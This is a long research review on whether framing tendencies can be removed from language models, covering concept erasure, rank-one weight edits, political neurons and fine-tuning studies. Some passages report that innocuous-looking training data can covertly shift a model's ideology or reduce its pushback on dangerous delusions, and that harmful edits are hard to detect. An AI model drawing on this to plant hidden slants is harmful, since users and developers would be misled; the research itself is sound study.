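A model that stops using a frame may have lost it or only suppressed it. Samanta and colleagues studied this difference in tiny autoencoders, networks that compress their input and then try to reconstruct it. An encoder compressed 16 features into four hidden numbers, and a decoder estimated all 16 from those four. Each feature was present in about one input in ten, independently of the others.

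With only four numbers to represent 16 features, some features had to share directions. The researchers placed two features, A and B, at opposite ends of one line, so that *r* = −1 and no linear edit could separate them. They compared several ways of removing B in 30 models. Detection of B is measured by AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in Tam's study. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

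| Change | Detection of B | Error in reconstructing A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.853 | 0.020 |
| Project out B's direction | 0.499 | 0.046 |
| Apply LEACE | 0.502 | 0.044 |
| Train the decoder to suppress B | 0.504 | 0.020 |

Both linear edits removed B but more than doubled the error on A. Suppression reduced B's output to zero without increasing the error on A. This worked because the decoder is nonlinear and replaces any negative output with zero, so training only had to push B's output below zero.

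The researchers had not trained the encoder, so the hidden numbers were unchanged and still contained B. To test how easily B would come back, they used a larger set of 100 models and restored one number, the constant that the decoder adds to B's output, to its value before suppression. Detection of B rose from 0.505 to 0.815. At a threshold that gave about 1 percent false alarms, the models detected B in 35.5 percent of the inputs that contained it. The recovery was only partial, because the models still estimated B's size poorly.

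Samanta and colleagues also tried removing the minus sign from B's suppressed output instead of restoring the constant. The output became much larger, which looked like recovery, but detection fell to 0.159, far worse than guessing, because the models now responded more strongly to A than to B. Researchers studying frames could easily mistake a stronger response for recovery in the same way. If an intervention makes a model write about health again, they should check that it does so only for closures where health is relevant.

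When the encoder also trained, at the same rate as the other part, the length of B's contribution to the hidden numbers shrank from 0.2000 to 0.0023, and restoring the constant no longer had any effect (0.501). To find out why, the researchers took models with a suppressed B, trained the whole network again, and varied what it trained on.

| Further training | Length of B's contribution | Linear probe for B | Tree-based probe for B |
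|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2000 | 0.867 | 0.931 |
| The other 15 outputs, with B in the inputs | 0.0025 | 0.508 | 0.718 |
| The other 15 outputs, with B always absent | 0.2000 | 0.702 | 0.927 |
| B's output only | 0.1756 | 0.882 | 0.944 |

Training on the other features caused most of the reduction in B, even though it placed no penalty on B's output. B was statistically independent of the other 15 features, so its presence in the shared numbers was noise that made those features harder to reconstruct. Shrinking B reduced the noise. This happened only if B appeared in the inputs, because otherwise it added no noise.

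Even then, a more flexible probe built from decision trees detected B with an AUROC of 0.718. Adding a little noise to the hidden numbers lowered this to 0.506, so the remaining trace of B was fragile.

The first result shows that a feature's absence from the output is weak evidence that it was deleted, because a single number may be all that suppresses it. The second shows that further training can weaken the feature itself, even training on examples meant only to preserve other abilities. A developer trying to remove a frame could not tell from the outputs alone whether the feature had been suppressed or weakened.

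However, the second result may not carry over to frames, because it depended on B being independent of everything the network had to keep, and frames are not independent of facts. For example, a story with a health frame is more likely to include a dust reading. Samanta and colleagues point out that when features are correlated, reconstruction can reward keeping part of the unwanted one. Training a model to preserve facts about pollution might therefore preserve the health frame.

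In their sweep of 1,200 training runs, networks sometimes placed A and B at opposite ends of a line without any instruction to do so. This happened in 13 of 240 runs when A and B appeared independently, and in 116 of 240 when the program removed one of them whenever both were present. Two frames that seldom appear in the same story, perhaps jobs and health, could also end up at opposite ends of a line, and deleting that one direction would then remove both. But the program also made A and B rarer, so keeping them apart may not be the only cause of the increase.

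A toy model can't show whether large language models hide frames or delete them, which would take recovery tests on those models. Here the researchers knew exactly what B was and where it entered the network, and had a saved copy of the constant they restored. Small changes to the design also changed the result. With one more trainable layer, restoring the constant raised detection only to 0.538, compared with 0.787 before suppression. With a smoother output function, suppression made B's output about 20 times smaller but didn't hide B, as detection was still 0.851. The researchers tried a similar change in a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, but say that it doesn't demonstrate selective recovery.

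### What linear erasure leaves behind

LEACE and SPLICE guarantee that no linear classifier can recover the erased label, but a nonlinear one still might. Suppose jobs stories have a value of either 3 or −3 along some direction, and health stories have a value of 0. If the two kinds of jobs story are equally common, both frames average 0, so the condition for linear erasure is already met. A classifier that squares the value can still separate the frames perfectly, because the square is 9 for every jobs story and 0 for every health story.

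Real activations contain information of this kind. In tests by Akbari and colleagues, the best earlier method left nonlinear classifiers 8 to 14 percentage points above guessing, depending on the dataset and on whether BERT had been fine-tuned. Their method, Obliviator, repeatedly adjusts the activations to reduce a measure of statistical dependence that captures nonlinear patterns, and it brought the classifiers down to about the level of guessing. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports an even better trade-off and offers a theoretical guarantee, but the guarantee relies on conditions on the whole population of texts, and a researcher has only a sample. Akbari and colleagues also judged success by training separate classifiers on the edited activations, so their tests don't show whether a language model could still write sensibly from them.

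Erased information can also leak through a later step. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) warns that if someone erases a concept and then trains a classifier for a different task, the concept may leak even if that classifier is nearly linear. A footnote in *LEACE* explains that a second classifier may be able to recover the concept from the probabilities the first one produces. A language model has dozens of nonlinear layers, so something similar could happen at many points.

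After a frame is erased at one layer, later layers can compute it again from the information that remains. This is one possible reason Tam's completions sometimes kept a political lean after ablation. LEACE therefore introduces concept scrubbing, which erases a concept at every layer. The erasers have to be fitted in layer order, because each edit changes the activations that the next layer produces, and an eraser fitted to the unedited model might miss the concept in its new form.

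The researchers tested scrubbing on parts of speech, such as noun and verb. In the 7-billion-weight LLaMA model, it raised prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions left the error at 0.69. Scrubbing with SAL instead raised the error to 3.24, and the researchers attribute the difference to collateral damage. These results show that the model relies heavily on parts of speech. A frame is a much narrower concept, and the paper leaves narrower concepts to future work.

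A more basic problem with erasing frames is that erasure targets the information in a text's activations, not the model's tendency to respond in a certain way. If a user supplies the six facts about Harrow Point as a plain list, the activations at layer 10 may contain no health frame to erase. The frame may first appear near the end of the network, when the model chooses its opening words. An eraser fitted to finished stories would remove whatever distinguishes a health story from a jobs story, which the model needs to recognize either frame or write one on request. Erasure could therefore damage these abilities without changing the tendency it was meant to remove.

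A better experiment would record activations just before the model starts its summary and label each one by the fact the model then puts first. The researcher could erase that label at every layer, use SPLICE's second requirement to protect the six facts, and check whether the model still writes a good health story when asked. Even if this worked, the weights that produce the tendency would not change.

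## Editing the weights that store particular associations

Model editing changes a small number of a model's weights, usually to replace one stored fact with another. Unlike steering, it has a lasting effect. Researchers designed the methods for facts such as where a building stands, so a developer who wanted to remove a frame would first have to express it in a form those methods can edit.

### A rank-one edit, step by step

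Editing methods treat a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, is located in, Seattle). An edit keeps the subject and relation and replaces the object. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME).

ROME changes one matrix of weights in one layer. Besides its attention heads, each layer has a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Meng and colleagues treat the last matrix in this part, *W*, as a memory. Its input is a list of numbers called a key, *k*, which identifies the subject. Its output, *Wk*, is called a value and carries what the model has learned about that subject. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME takes four steps:

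1. Find the layer. Causal tracing, the method that Asghari and Nenno later used on frames, pointed to the feed-forward parts of the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name.
2. Compute the key. The program puts 50 short random texts in front of "Space Needle" and averages the input to *W* at the last token.
3. Compute the new value. The program searches for an output, *m*, that makes the model answer "Paris" but barely changes how it completes "Space Needle is a".
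4. Change the matrix so that the key now produces *m*, while disturbing the other stored values as little as possible.

The last step has an exact solution, which also shows how far an edit spreads. If another subject has the key *q*, its output changes by

change = *s*(*m* − *Wk*), where *s* = (*q* · *C*⁻¹*k*) ÷ (*k* · *C*⁻¹*k*)

Here *C* describes how keys vary in ordinary text. For the edited subject, *q* equals *k*, so *s* is 1 and the output becomes *m*. The edit is called "rank-one" because it moves every other subject's output along the same line, by different amounts. Suppose *C* has no effect, the Space Needle's key is (1, 0), and the edit has to change its output by (3, −1). The output for a subject with the key (0.6, 0.8) then changes by (1.8, −0.6), and the output for one with the key (0, 1) doesn't change.

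Meng and colleagues tested ROME by inserting false facts into GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. The false answer became more likely than the true one in essentially every case, and in 96 percent of cases when they reworded the prompt. For similar subjects whose answers should not have changed, the true answer was more likely than the false one 75 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent before editing. The edits also had effects beyond the inserted facts. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model wrote that Curie had invented the first vaccine.

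### Where to edit, and what an edit changes

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that knowing where a model stores a fact, as estimated by causal tracing, barely helps predict which layer to edit. The study used 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, and compared how strongly causal tracing pointed to a layer with how well ROME worked there. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's usual choice for this model, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 percent.

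So even if Asghari and Nenno correctly identified the layers where a model retrieves the strict father frame, a developer couldn't assume those were the best layers to edit. And a successful edit wouldn't show that the changed weights had stored the frame.

An edit can also produce the right answer without changing what the model believes. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested nine methods by adding the word "not". In their example, an edit changes the native language of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. These are the results for MEMIT, a successor to ROME that edits many facts at once, on one set of facts in Llama 3 8B:

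| Statement used for the edit | Prompt | Model gives the edit's answer |
|---|---|---|
| "… is English" | "… is" | 98.2% |
| "… is English" | "… is not" | 69.4% |
| "… is not English" | "… is not" | 97.8% |
| "… is not English" | "… is" | 81.5% |

The edit seems to have tied the name to the word "English", largely regardless of the words in between. The edit may not have caused some of the answers in the second row, since "not English but French" is a natural way to finish the sentence. The problem was also smaller on another set of facts, where the figure in the second row was only 6.2 percent.

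Liu and colleagues also asked edited models whether the new statement was true or false. After MEMIT edits, Qwen2.5 7B produced the new answer 93.4 percent of the time but classified the statement correctly only 37.3 percent of the time.

The old fact may also survive the edit. A model's software normally splits a text into tokens in one standard way, but other splits are possible, such as "phon" and "e" instead of "phone". In *The Tokens Remember*, Baser, Nawal and colleagues (2026) found that 38.6 percent of alternative splits brought back the original answer, averaged over several editing and unlearning methods. An edit can therefore stop a model from giving a fact under the standard split while leaving the fact in the weights. When they made edits resist alternative splits, the edits disturbed neighboring knowledge more. Chatbot users can't usually choose how the software splits their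 text, so this weakness matters mostly for models that people can download.

### Why a frame doesn't fit the form

Suppose Harrow Point were a real town, and a model had learned from the news that the terminal there closed because of the port authority's vote. This fact can be written as the triple (Harrow Point terminal, closed because of, the vote). A developer could replace "the vote" with "falling coal shipments", and the model would then give that as the cause of the closure. But if the model tends to look for an official to blame whenever a plant closes, it would still do so the next time a steelworks closed.

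The edit might not even remove the blame from Harrow Point. Meng and colleagues note that ROME's edits work in only one direction, so changing the model's answer about where the Space Needle is doesn't change its answer about which landmark Seattle is known for. Similarly, the model's output could still attribute the rise in unemployment to the vote, or list the closure among the vote's effects. Each of these claims would need its own edit. And if the vote and the shrinking coal trade both contributed, the edit would replace one partial explanation with another.

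Editing an association with a broader subject, such as (plant closures, are mainly about, jobs), may not change how a model summarizes six facts about a coal terminal. ROME finds its key from the words "plant closures", which the model may never process while writing that summary. The object is also a problem because it is a word or phrase that completes a sentence, while a framing disposition determines which facts come first and which the model leaves out.

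Editing is better suited to testing whether a fact can change while the frame stays fixed. A researcher could edit the number of workers at a real plant, then check whether the model's summaries still open with the lost jobs. The standard tests check only whether the new answer appears, whether it survives rewording, and whether similar subjects keep their old answers.

### Editing judgements, personalities and concepts

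Some researchers have applied editing to broader targets. An early example is *Editing Personality for Large Language Models* (2023), which aimed to change a model's personality as expressed in its opinions on specified topics, according to the survey *Trends in Integration of Knowledge and Large Language Models* (2023). Personality in this sense is closer to a disposition than a fact is.

In *CounterMoral*, Ripa and Davies (2026) edited moral judgements in GPT-2 XL by fitting them into triples of action, verb and judgement. One edit changed what cheating on an exam illustrates from "dishonesty" to "creativity". They made 1,200 such edits, one at a time.

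| Method | What it changes | Original wording | Action reworded | Verb reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | One matrix | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| LoRA | Small added matrices, by training | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| IKE | Only the prompt | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

The scores measure how often the model gave the new judgement. ROME did badly when the action was worded differently because it had computed its key from the original words. LoRA did much better. Ripa and Davies suggest that moral reasoning may be spread more widely through a model's weights than facts are, but ROME's dependence on the exact subject is enough to explain its low score.

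One of Ripa and Davies's edits comes close to changing a frame. It changed the effect of funding wildlife conservation from "protects biodiversity" to "protects tourism". Both can be true, so the edit changes which benefit the model mentions without making its answer false. A change of frame would leave the model still knowing that conservation protects biodiversity, but none of the scores measures whether it did. They did find that the edit had almost no effect on judgements about other actions, but they describe that test as limited.

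Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, found that edits can spread much further. They edited how models behave or judge in one moral scenario, then tested the models on others. A single edit could make a model choose the moral option more or less often across many scenarios, depending on the edit's direction. Changing weights generally had more effect than adding an instruction to the prompt. Huang and colleagues also warn that harmful edits can be hard to detect.

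How far a rank-one edit spreads depends on how similar the keys are, not on whether the situations are alike in meaning. Two descriptions of cheating could have quite different keys, while two unrelated scenarios that end in the same word could have similar ones. This may explain why one edit fails when someone rewords the action and another changes a model's behavior in unrelated situations, but the explanation is speculative, and the two studies also used different models. If this is right, a rank-one edit is a poor tool for removing a frame, because a developer would want to remove the frame from every plant closure and nothing else.

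Work on concept unlearning still represents facts as triples but removes more of them at once. *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (Yamashita, Yamanaka et al., 2025) defines a concept as a person, event or other entity together with every triple that includes it. To forget Harry Potter, a model must stop naming the character when asked who defeated Voldemort, and stop answering "Hogwarts" when asked where Harry Potter studied. This method would delete all the facts about the Harrow Point terminal that someone removing a frame wants to keep.

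### Political neurons

Zhang and colleagues studied political neurons rather than triples. They wanted to know why fine-tuning a model to lean right on one topic, such as race, also moves it right on others, such as the economy. A neuron here is a single number inside the feed-forward part of a layer.

The researchers trained a left-leaning and a right-leaning version of each of four models on each of six topics. For each topic, they ran both versions on the same text, measured how much each neuron's activity differed, and selected the roughly 5 percent of neurons with the largest differences. They called neurons selected for all six topics "general" and the other selected neurons "topic-specific". General neurons made up about 4.35 percent of all neurons and topic-specific ones about 0.65 percent, so most of the neurons selected for any one topic were selected for all six.

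That overlap could have nothing to do with politics, because a neuron whose activity is usually high might differ between any two versions of a model, whatever their training. To test whether the neurons affect political stance, Zhang and colleagues copied their activity from a right-leaning version into the original model while it wrote. Copying the activity of the general neurons moved the model's answers to the right on every topic, while copying that of topic-specific neurons mainly affected the matching topic.

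They then repeated the right-leaning training with the general neurons' output weights frozen. GPT-4o-mini labeled each answer left or right, and they averaged the labels for each topic into a stance between −1 and 1. The table shows the typical (root mean square) change in stance for Llama 3.1 8B on the five topics left out of the training.

| Training topic | Ordinary training | General neurons frozen | Random neurons frozen |
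|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| Economy | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| Immigration | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| Science | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Race | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.51 |

On average, freezing the general neurons reduced the spread by about a third, from 0.63 to 0.42. Zhang and colleagues call this a reduction of about 20 percent, which matches the absolute drop of 0.21. They report that the model still moved as far right on the topic it was trained on. Scores for grammar and relevance hardly changed, but neither would reveal a loss of factual knowledge.

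Even with the general neurons frozen, about two-thirds of the spread remained. Freezing more neurons didn't help. When Zhang and colleagues selected 25 percent of neurons instead of 5, the spread from crime rose from 0.43 back to 0.70. They attribute this to the larger selection separating general from topic-specific neurons less precisely. But it also includes the smaller selection, so the stance must also be able to spread through weights outside the original set.

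The experiment prevented a new stance from spreading but did not remove an old one, which is its main limitation as evidence about frames. The original models already leaned left on nearly every topic, and freezing neurons would tend to preserve whatever those neurons contributed to that lean. The instructions for generating answers also called for a response "reflecting a leaning perspective", so the scores may partly measure how a model slants an answer on request, which is closer to an ability to apply a frame than to a tendency to apply one.

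A developer removing a frame would also want the change to spread to other topics. If the developer trained a model to stop opening its summaries of coal mine closures with the lost jobs, the change should carry over to summaries of cannery and steelworks closures. To achieve this, the developer might train the general neurons and freeze the ones specific to coal, which could also help protect what the model knows about coal.

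## How true training data can give a model a frame

A developer who trains a model to stop using the jobs frame would probably also train it on a retain set, which is a set of examples meant to preserve what the model knows about plant closures. Whoever writes an example chooses which fact comes first and what tone to use, even when the dust reading, the number of workers and the closing date are all correct. If a public health agency had written most of the examples, the developer could remove the jobs frame and add the health frame using only true statements.

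### Economics answers that changed views on crime

In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) tested how far small sets of reasonable-looking examples can shift a model. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, separately on datasets of 50 to 200 question-and-answer pairs. For the main comparison, they took 200 economics questions and gave each a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced answer, all in dry academic prose. They then asked the fine-tuned models about topics that weren't in the training data.

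A judge model rated each answer from 0 (right) to 1 (left), and the shift on a question was

shift = average score after fine-tuning − average score before

Graham and colleagues use "breadth" for the range of untrained topics on which a model's answers shift, and "amplification" for how much more fine-tuning shifts the model's answers than few-shot prompting does. Their few-shot prompt gave the original model five of the training examples and, to give prompting a fair chance, told it to keep the same perspective and values on all topics.

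Training on right-leaning economics answers moved the model to the right on other topics too, by 0.32 on criminal justice, 0.25 on the environment and 0.13 on cultural taste. Training on left-leaning answers moved it to the left by 0.20, 0.17 and 0.20 on the same topics. Answers about vacations and food also shifted, but answers about hobbies such as jigsaw puzzles barely did. The judge's own leanings can't explain this pattern, because it also appeared when the models chose between two options. The model trained on right-leaning answers chose the left-leaning option 23 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for the one trained on left-leaning answers.

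This table compares fine-tuning with prompting. The last column averages the published shifts for ten untrained topics.

| Examples | Method | Shift on economics | Average shift on other topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning | Fine-tuning | −0.23 | −0.21 |
| Right-leaning | Five in the prompt | −0.22 | −0.01 |
| Left-leaning | Fine-tuning | +0.26 | +0.20 |
| Left-leaning | Five in the prompt | +0.22 | +0.15 |

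On economics, prompting shifted answers nearly as much as training did. On other topics, training amplified the shift mostly on the right, since five left-leaning examples in the prompt already produced about three-quarters of the left-leaning model's shift. Graham and colleagues suggest using few-shot prompting as a low-compute way to predict which way fine-tuning will push a model. For criminal justice, though, the right-leaning examples in the prompt moved answers 0.11 to the left, so the prediction would have been wrong.

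Training on the balanced answers also moved the model to the right, by 0.11 on criminal justice and 0.10 on the environment. Graham and colleagues take this to mean that even balanced economics has right-leaning implications relative to the original model. But the original model may have leaned left, in which case balanced answers could have pulled it toward the center. On economics questions, its score went from 0.54 to 0.50, the midpoint of the scale. In a repeat of the experiment on Gemma 3 12B, a smaller model from Google, balanced training moved the average on other topics from 0.58 to 0.52.

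Tone mattered too. When Graham and colleagues rewrote the balanced answers in a chatbot's usual style, keeping the content the same, no topic shifted by more than 0.04. Rewriting the right-leaning answers the same way cut the shift on criminal justice from 0.32 to 0.11 but hardly changed the shift on the environment.

Some fine-tuned models also gave extreme answers, such as endorsing claims about race and intelligence. On prompts meant to draw out extreme right-wing views, the balanced model scored as high for extremity as the right-leaning one (0.28, compared with 0.09 for the original model). Many of these prompts already contained the extreme view, so a high score may only show that a model tends to agree with the prompt. Open questions about what the model thinks of a particular group are a better test of disposition. A judge rated 28 percent of the right-leaning model's answers to these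 questions as extreme, and none of the balanced model's. There were only eight such questions, so the 28 percent is a rough estimate.

The economics data have a serious weakness as evidence about frames because the answers make conflicting claims. On the question of the best tax base, the right-leaning answer says that taxing capital has especially large efficiency costs and often reduces revenue. The left-leaning answer says that well-designed systems can tax capital without massive avoidance. An economist could investigate both claims. Models trained on the two sets of answers therefore learned different beliefs about taxes as well as different emphases.

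### Changing the tone or the emphasis

Two of the other datasets come closer to changing a frame while keeping the facts. For one, Graham and colleagues answered 100 questions about food safety in three ways. The first set was accurate and scientific in tone. The second was meant to keep the same content but sound like "a polished wellness publication", with talk of purity and contamination. The third was pseudoscience.

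After training, a judge scored the models' answers on other subjects from 0 (rigorously scientific) to 1 (credulous). The researchers also gave the models 40 prompts in which users described dangerous delusions or plans, such as skipping chemotherapy, and scored from 0 to 1 how firmly the models pushed back.

| Training data | Credulity on health | Credulity on hobbies | Pushback |
|---|---|---|---|
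| None (original model) | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Accurate, scientific tone | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.82 |
| Accurate, wellness tone | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Pseudoscience | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.10 |

The credulity scores are hard to trust because they changed so much for hobbies, which were supposed to be a control. It isn't clear what a credulous answer about jigsaw puzzles would be, so the judge was probably responding at least partly to tone. *PolBiX* (2025) found a related problem in six language models, whose ratings of a claim's truth depended significantly on whether it contained judgmental words.

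Pushback is more informative because it measures whether the model corrects a dangerous belief. The wellness tone lowered the pushback score by 0.24 compared with the scientific tone. In one case, a user blamed a 5G tower for intrusive thoughts. The original model firmly corrected this, while the wellness model sympathized and called it "completely understandable" that the user wanted to take decisive action. None of the wellness model's answers to the eight open questions about groups were extreme, so the change was much narrower than the one caused by pseudoscience.

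However, the wellness answers may not have kept exactly the same facts. In the published example, the scientific answer says that *Listeria* can multiply in a refrigerator. Both answers are sensible, but the wellness answer leaves this out and adds a rule about throwing away food after two hours. It also has a narrator, who checks the refrigerator with a thermometer and composts leftovers. If this example is typical, the rewrite changed the choice of facts, the tone and the apparent author together.

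The other dataset contains 50 pieces of sales advice about supplements. According to Graham and colleagues, every claim in it has research support and every dose is within the studied range. The answers stress whatever favors the product and end by inviting the customer to buy. Training on them lowered pushback from 0.74 to 0.59, and the resulting model supported a user who described grandiose delusions and had stopped taking antipsychotics.

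This dataset is probably the closest to emphasis framing, because a seller can mislead a customer by choosing which true claims to make. But its claims are not all well supported. One answer tells a customer on a ketogenic diet to salt food aggressively because "you're not hitting dangerous levels", which the seller can't know without asking about blood pressure. The dataset also lacks a matched set of answers that make the same claims without the sales pitch. The model may have learned from the emphasis, the enthusiasm, or the habit of going along with what a customer wants.

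Low pushback isn't specific to wellness either. The pushback score fell to 0.51, the second lowest, after training on 62 right-leaning answers to practical business questions, and to 0.67 after training on balanced answers to such questions. Graham and colleagues report no margins of error for these scores. The comparison between the two accurate food-safety datasets is stronger evidence than the supplement result because those datasets at least share the same questions.

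### Did the models lose facts?

Graham and colleagues report that fine-tuning left general capabilities intact, except after pseudoscience training. Their evidence is accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. The original model solved 94.6 percent, the wellness model 94.5 percent and the supplement model 95.5 percent. But training could remove facts about how insulin works without lowering these scores. The paper's appendices add tests of opinions, preferences and physical directions, but none of factual recall. So we can't tell whether the wellness model had lost the information that 5G towers don't cause intrusive thoughts, or still had it but didn't output it.

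Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, ran the kind of factual tests that are missing here. They took 3,667 replies from real chatbot conversations and rewrote them to sound warmer while keeping the same content. They then fine-tuned five models, from Llama 8B to GPT-4o, on the rewrites and asked the models questions with checkable answers.

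The warm models' error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.2 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. When the user also stated a false belief, their error rates were 11 points higher than the original models'. Scores on GSM8K hardly changed, which confirms that this benchmark can fail to detect factual errors of this kind.

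Fine-tuning in general doesn't seem to be the cause. Ibrahim and colleagues trained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, and the resulting models' error rates ranged from 13 percentage points lower than the original models' to 3 points higher.

The facts were probably still in the models. Four of the five scored about as well as before on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, although Llama 8B's score fell by 8.6 points. Instructing two of the original models to be warm also increased errors, though less consistently, and an instruction can't erase anything from the weights. Warmth seems more likely to have affected when the models stated what they knew. Warmth is a tone rather than a frame, but a developer who checked a retain set only for false statements could run into the same problem.

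### Truthfulness training and political lean

Training on facts can also seem to change a model's politics. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) studied reward models, which score text so that developers can train another model to write text that scores well. They trained three sizes of reward model on each of four datasets of true and false statements, covering everyday facts, science, entities in Wikipedia and common misconceptions. They then compared the models' scores for 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning statements on the same topics.

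In 11 of the 12 cases, the left-leaning statements got higher scores on average, and the gap usually grew with model size. The lean was strong on labor unions and reversed on taxes and the death penalty. Fulay and colleagues had removed the little political content they found, about 2 percent of one dataset and less than 1 percent of the others. They also trained a simple model that used only three-word sequences, to see whether true statements and left-leaning ones shared a style. A shared style could explain the result for one dataset but not the other three.

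Later work points to the models' original training as a source of their political lean. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found that, on eight policy issues, the stances in models' training data had a correlation of 0.88 with the stances the models expressed. Most of the models already had these stances before any fine-tuning, so training on facts may have strengthened or exposed an existing lean. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) also gives some support for the effect of size. It found that models favored left-leaning German parties on a voting-advice questionnaire, and that larger models favored them most.

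Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) pose a more serious challenge in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*. They fine-tuned four models on four politically charged datasets and four neutral ones. The neutral datasets changed the models' political test scores about as often as the charged ones did. With Mistral 7B, all eight datasets produced a significant change. A change in score after fine-tuning therefore doesn't show that the model learned politics from the data.

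Fulay and colleagues didn't compare truthfulness with other training goals, so their result could be a general side effect of fine-tuning. Graham and colleagues' main result is harder to explain this way, because left- and right-leaning answers to the same questions moved the model in opposite directions, which a general side effect wouldn't do.

Fulay and colleagues' work shows that training reward models on true statements can also give them a political lean, but it doesn't show that the two are inseparable. Yoon Kim, an MIT researcher who was not involved, suggested to MIT News that the cause may be entangled representations that are hard to separate. That would fit the overlapping directions researchers have found in activations, but nobody has measured the overlap in these reward models.

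### An author or a set of weights

There are two main explanations for why training on a narrow dataset changes a model's answers on other topics. The model may infer what kind of person would write the training answers and respond as that person would. Or it may learn to give certain considerations more weight, as in the weighting model, and apply the same weights to other topics. Right-leaning economics answers could change the model's views on environmental rules either way, since they suggest that a conservative economist wrote them and also stress efficiency over equality.

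The best evidence that a model infers an author from its training data comes from data with almost no considerations to weigh. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes and retests an experiment in which Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer requests for a bird species with outdated names from an 1838 book. The model began to answer unrelated questions as if it were living in the 19th century. A list of bird names contains no argument, but it suggests when the writer lived. The effect is much weaker in small open models. Clarke and colleagues found that it also depends on what else is in the training data, so testing a set of examples on its own may give a misleading result.

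Results from Graham and colleagues' music datasets suggest the same thing. One dataset was written in the voice of a snobbish professor who considers classical music superior. Training on it moved the model to the right on personal relationships (0.19) but slightly to the left on the environment (0.08). A greater weight on tradition would explain the first shift better than the second, but a professor might plausibly hold both views.

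Neither explanation covers every result. Models trained on right-leaning answers became more likely to choose "right" when asked which way to turn at a fork in the road, and models trained on left-leaning answers became less likely to. Conservatives don't turn right more often than other people, so the training had apparently strengthened an association with the word itself.

Studies of how far trained behavior spreads offer indirect evidence. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 120 models to show a behavior, such as flattery, under one of 15 system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation). The closer the prompt put the model to the state of its default assistant character, the further the behavior tended to spread (the correlation was 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in another). When they first trained a model to respond to a "playful"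 prompt as it would by default, behavior it learned later under that prompt spread more widely. This suggests that training can change a character shared across situations. But their measure of closeness compares average activations, which could reflect other similarities between prompts, and they studied spread between prompts rather than between topics.

*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel et al., 2026) found that traits also differ in how they spread. In five models trained to give unsafe medical advice, the rate of unsafe advice on other subjects closely tracked the rate on medical questions. Training only the last few layers weakened this link, so the models could learn the trait while spreading it less to other subjects. The same restriction made almost no difference for flattery. If every such shift came from adopting a new character in the same way, we might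 expect the two traits to respond alike.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying the author and the emphasis independently. A researcher could fine-tune three copies of a model, each on a different set of accurate stories about plant closures that all put the jobs first. One set would sound like a conservative business columnist, another like a left-wing union organizer, and the third would mix many voices.

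| Test after training | If the model infers an author | If it learns weights |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of new closures | Jobs come first, least reliably with mixed voices | Jobs come first in all three |
| Whether a warehouse should automate | The columnist and organizer versions disagree | All three give jobs more weight |
| Gun laws or taste in music | The columnist and organizer versions disagree | Little change in any version |

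Changing one fact at a time, as in the dust-reading test, would show whether the weight on jobs had changed. This test couldn't settle the question alone, because an inferred author has priorities too, and a columnist and an organizer may also hold different beliefs about why plants close.

Writing a retain set in many different voices might help if models infer an author, because the examples would be less likely to suggest any single one. It wouldn't help if models learn how much weight to give each kind of fact and most of the examples lead with the same kind. Reading the examples may not reveal either problem. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) showed machine learning researchers datasets that read like ordinary training data and asked them to pick out a behavior each would cause. The researchers were right 63 percent of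 the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and 86 percent for a frontier language model given the same datasets.

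## Training a frame away

If a few hundred examples can give a model a slant, further training might also remove one. Researchers have tried three approaches to removing political slant, toxic language, stereotypes and bad character traits, rather than frames: rewarding a model for treating opposing sides alike, training it to stop using a direction in its activations, and blocking a direction while it learns something else. Political slant is the closest of these targets to a frame, because much of it is selective emphasis and one-sided accounts of causes.

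### Rewarding even treatment

Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, studied slant that is hard to notice in a single answer. For example, saying that a speech contained controversial claims but went over well leaves a different impression from saying that it went over well but contained controversial claims, even though the facts are the same. They list 38 such techniques, including burying a point in the middle of a paragraph, leaving out context, and blaming one side's failures on bad luck and the other's on bad character.

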